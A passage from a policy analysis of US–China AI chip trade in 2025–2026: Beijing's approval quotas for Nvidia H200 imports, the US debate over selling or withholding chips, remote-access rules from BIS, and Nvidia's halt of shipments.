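That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Companies may order Nvidia's cards, but Beijing can still block the purchases. Strong demand gives a protectionist government a reason to control imports, since companies would not buy enough Chinese chips by choice. Officials' apparent willingness to let the cards in is harder to explain. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that MIIT had asked companies for their purchase plans and signalled that it could allow some of the purchases. A year earlier, the internet regulator had told companies to cancel orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D.

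The shortage is the most likely reason for the change. In *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Liu linked MIIT's signal to companies' struggle to find enough computing power for chatbots and agents. If Huawei can sell every chip it can find memory for, imported cards take few sales from it in the short run.

Far fewer cards will also arrive than the orders suggest. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. For the three companies, that means 150,000 to 300,000 cards, with the combined arithmetic throughput of at most about 91,000 H200s. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed an even lower estimate. Buyers who expect rationing also have a reason to order more than they need, so the 3 million cards ordered may overstate real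 demand. Commercial deliveries are not due until early 2027.

Protecting domestic chipmakers is still a plausible motive, but Beijing seems to adjust the protection to the shortage. That doesn't explain the H200s in Hong Kong, because a shortage that justifies letting in cards for inference should also justify letting in more of the chips China most needs for training. Officials may worry more about the H200 because it is a stronger competitor and would tie the leading AI developers to Nvidia, or they may have wanted something in return for letting it in.

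### Approvals as leverage in trade talks

McGuire argues that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He reasons that Chinese companies needed any computing power they could get, so Beijing was either pressing Washington for better chips or overestimating what its own industry could produce. He considers the first far more likely. He cites no documents or witnesses, and he doesn't consider the possibility that Beijing understood the shortage and accepted it to build up its own suppliers.

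The timing gives him some support. Chinese regulators discouraged H20 purchases in August 2025, and in December, after trade negotiations, Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200. But Chinese customs officials blocked the H200 within weeks, which is hard to explain if Beijing's goal was a better chip. Chinese negotiators could have been holding out for Blackwell chips or for something outside the chip trade. No official quoted in the accounts of Beijing's decisions in January, July and November 2026 tied approvals to an American concession.

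Holding back approvals also puts more pressure on Nvidia than on the US government, which should already have collected its 25% duty on the licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing can still threaten future sales, which gives Nvidia a strong incentive to lobby on Beijing's behalf.

Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, linked the July easing to both American export leverage and China's drive for self-reliance. The two motives can coexist, but the reported conditions suggest self-reliance is the main one. Asking each buyer why a Chinese chip would not do, and steering inference to domestic processors, helps Huawei and its Chinese rivals whether or not Washington offers anything in return.

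## What the requirement did to American export-control strategy

Throughout 2025, Americans argued over whether to let China buy advanced AI chips, and most of them assumed that China would buy as many as it could. Beijing's approval requirement undercut that assumption. The large H200 sales that the case for selling depended on, and that opponents had warned about, did not happen.

### The case for selling

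Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of selling to China. He argued that if Nvidia left the market, Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's chips. Huawei would spend the revenue on better chips, which it could also sell abroad, and Nvidia would have less money for research in the United States. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

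David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, favoured selling China older chips, so that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei while the United States kept its best technology to itself. But on 12 December 2025, days after the first reports of the approval requirement, he told Bloomberg, "They're rejecting our chips", and said he thought China wanted independence in semiconductors.

Nvidia's sales to China were too small to do what Huang and Sacks had hoped. They came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, which is too little to make much difference to its research budget. Even if all those sales were H200s, the roughly 89,000 chips would provide only a tenth of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output.

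Larger H200 sales might not have cost Huawei much revenue at first, because memory supply limits its output more than demand does. Over time, they would have pushed down the prices Huawei could charge and given its customers less reason to put up with its immature software.

The argument that H200 sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software depends on fewer chips being sold. A leading AI company that trains on 10,000 H200s has a good reason to keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA platform. But if it runs its finished models on Chinese processors, as officials want, its engineers also have to adapt those models to Chinese software. The more of this work they do, the easier it becomes for the company to leave Nvidia later.

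One American gain, the 25% import duty, does not depend on Beijing at all. If Nvidia declared the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at $27,000 each, the duty came to:

600,000 × $27,000 × 0.25 = $4.05 billion

That is more than Nvidia's Hopper revenue from China in the quarter. But it is a tax on an American company and does nothing to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

### The case for withholding

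Opponents of the sales point to China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. McGuire estimated in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, though at a higher cost.

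The warning was based on large sales, but by November only tens of thousands of H200s had reportedly reached mainland China. Beijing had limited the quantity of chips much as opponents of the sales wanted Washington to do.

But Beijing also reportedly chose to admit chips for training, where they help Chinese developers most and where even a fairly small number can be useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as the H200. The 10,000 or so H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each received would make a cluster nearly five times as large. Leading American companies train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so these deliveries don't close the gap. A Chinese company could still use them to train a much better model than it could on domestic chips alone.

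Few of the chips Washington approved were delivered, which advocates of selling can cite as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Opponents can fairly reply that the US government approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips without knowing how many Beijing would let in, so the low number of deliveries is weak evidence that the American policy was safe.

### Whether refusal shows confidence or weakness

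The two camps can also draw opposite lessons from the refusal. In May 2025, Huang called American chip controls a failure, saying they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. Someone who agrees with him can take Beijing's reluctance as a sign that it now trusts Huawei to meet the country's needs, and that further American restrictions would only speed up the loss of the Chinese market.

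Those who want to withhold the chips see Beijing's refusal as protection for an industry that would lose customers in open competition. If buyers thought Huawei's chips were as good, they would not have ordered so many H200s or paid double for them on the mainland. Beijing would also have little reason to ask each company why domestic chips don't meet its needs if it were confident in them.

The evidence about buyers suggests that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing may also be accepting a shortage now because it expects their chips to catch up in a few years. If so, selling H200s would give Chinese companies computing power in the meantime, and Nvidia would still lose them as customers. Huang's argument works best if Nvidia can make itself hard to replace, which Beijing's conditions seem designed to prevent.

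### Two limits on the same imports

Because a chip needs both permissions, lawful imports into the mainland cannot exceed the smaller of two numbers:

lawful imports ≤ min(US allowance, Beijing's quota)

James reported an American limit of 100,000 chips per company, which would allow ten companies to receive 1,000,000 in total. Beijing's reported quota was possibly under 200,000. On those figures, Beijing's limit would cap mainland imports, and four fifths of the American allowance would have no effect on them.

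The table takes 200,000 as Beijing's quota and shows what happens when either government changes its number.

| Change | US allowance | Beijing's quota | Most that can enter | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Beijing |
| Washington doubles its allowance | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | Beijing |
| Washington cuts it to 15,000 per company | 150,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 | Washington |
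| Beijing raises its quota to 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | Beijing |
| Beijing drops its quota | 1,000,000 | none | 1,000,000 | Washington |

Beijing's quota is about a fifth of Washington's allowance, so Washington would have to cut the allowance by more than 80% to reduce the number of H200s entering the mainland. Raising the allowance would not increase imports either, so offering to raise it gives Washington little leverage as long as Beijing holds to its quota. Beijing can increase imports fivefold without needing a larger allowance.

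Beijing's reported quota is smaller than either estimate of what Washington has allowed. Licensing records support a figure of 75,000 chips per company, so ten companies could receive 750,000. BIS had approved at most about 579,000 Nvidia chips by May, and that figure is still nearly three times the quota. In July, Li described a broader group of licensed buyers, and each new licence widens the gap.

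The real maximum may be lower than the formula gives, because both limits also apply to each company. If Beijing allowed one company 150,000 chips and another 50,000, the first could import only 100,000 under its US licence, so the total would be 150,000 instead of 200,000.

These figures give opponents of the sales their best reason not to rely on Beijing's restraint. China's quota is an unpublished policy, and officials have already changed course several times. If they dropped the quota, up to a million H200s could enter China under the reported American allowances, with more computing power than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The US government could then try to suspend the licences, but some of the chips are already in Hong Kong.

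### Chips outside the mainland

Beijing's quota covers only chips that enter the mainland, so it does not stop Chinese companies from using H200s elsewhere. Regulators have reportedly told companies to keep most of their US allowance of H200s outside the mainland. An engineer in Beijing can remotely train a model on chips in Hong Kong and then download it.

Location matters for China's chip policy because H200s in Hong Kong leave mainland data centres free to buy from Huawei. Washington is more concerned with who gets the computing power. If ten companies use 200,000 chips on the mainland and the other 800,000 in Hong Kong, they have the full million, and Beijing's quota has not reduced their computing power. Hong Kong's electricity supply would probably limit them to well under 800,000 chips there.

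American licensing rules cover Hong Kong and also apply to Chinese companies abroad. In June 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and Beijing criticised it. Lawyers considered the guidance mostly a clarification because earlier rules already prevented these subsidiaries from buying advanced chips freely, according to Liu (2026) in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

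BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips it could not buy, possibly including the more advanced Blackwell chips, if they were in a foreign data centre owned by someone else.

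Chinese developers also rent computing power, so the number of H200s they buy is a poor measure of how much they have. Renting also limits the harm Beijing's refusals do to them, because a company that cannot import H200s may be able to rent better chips abroad.

### Pressure from Congress

Members of Congress had proposed several ways to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. BIS's January rule then set a similar condition for H200 licences.

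That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act in December to bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from loosening its chip controls.

Unlike these three bills, the Remote Access Security Act deals mainly with rented computing. It would extend export-control law to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

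### The November rule on rented computing

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect three days later while the agency collected comments. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

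The rule still regulates the movement of chips, but its requirements now also depend on who will use them remotely. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies if the companies' headquarters or ultimate parent are in Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case.

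Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in combined total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of arithmetic power. For the H200, that works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it supplies Chinese companies with the computing power of about 758 H200s. The 10,000 that ByteDance reportedly received are about 13 times that number. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS counts data centres together if they are networked into a single system.

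The rule also requires a licence if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

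Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users, are exempt. The exemption could be useful to ByteDance and Alibaba, but it may be hard to police because the same chips can train a language model.

BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also threatened import restrictions, tighter chip controls and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

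John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. That is true of Blackwell and Rubin, but BIS's summary of the new rule does not mention any change to the January policy on the H200, so Nvidia can apparently still seek licences to sell it there.

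The rule may make Beijing's quota a bigger problem for Chinese companies. If they can rent less computing power abroad, they have more reason to ask for H200s at home. Beijing then has to choose between admitting more of the chips and letting its AI developers fall further behind. That could help Nvidia, but the day after BIS filed the rule, the company announced that it had stopped shipping.

### Nvidia stops shipping

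Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast. AsiaOne reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast, but the decision to stop shipping was new. Beijing's restrictions are an obvious possible cause, because Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

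The change of management may also have contributed. Huang, who had lobbied for months to ease the H200 rules, had resigned the week before. Caixin described the new management as clearly more cautious about China and reported that the new chair had rejected Huang's offer to return. On the day of Kress's announcement, Nvidia unveiled a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risks. The chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

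American policy was also changing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the November rule the first policy response to the controversy around Huang. Nvidia may have expected Washington to restrict the H200 next, but neither Kress nor BIS has said so.

The halt adds a third limit to the calculation. As long as Nvidia ships nothing, no new supplies will arrive, whatever the two governments allow. Beijing could still admit the chips in Hong Kong if Nvidia agreed to release them and the existing US licences covered the buyers.

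In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that Washington could bargain with China over technology controls or firmly enforce its restrictions on chips and computing power. They consider a middle path more likely. The November rules fit that description because they tighten access to rented chips but let BIS approve both rentals and H200 sales case by case.
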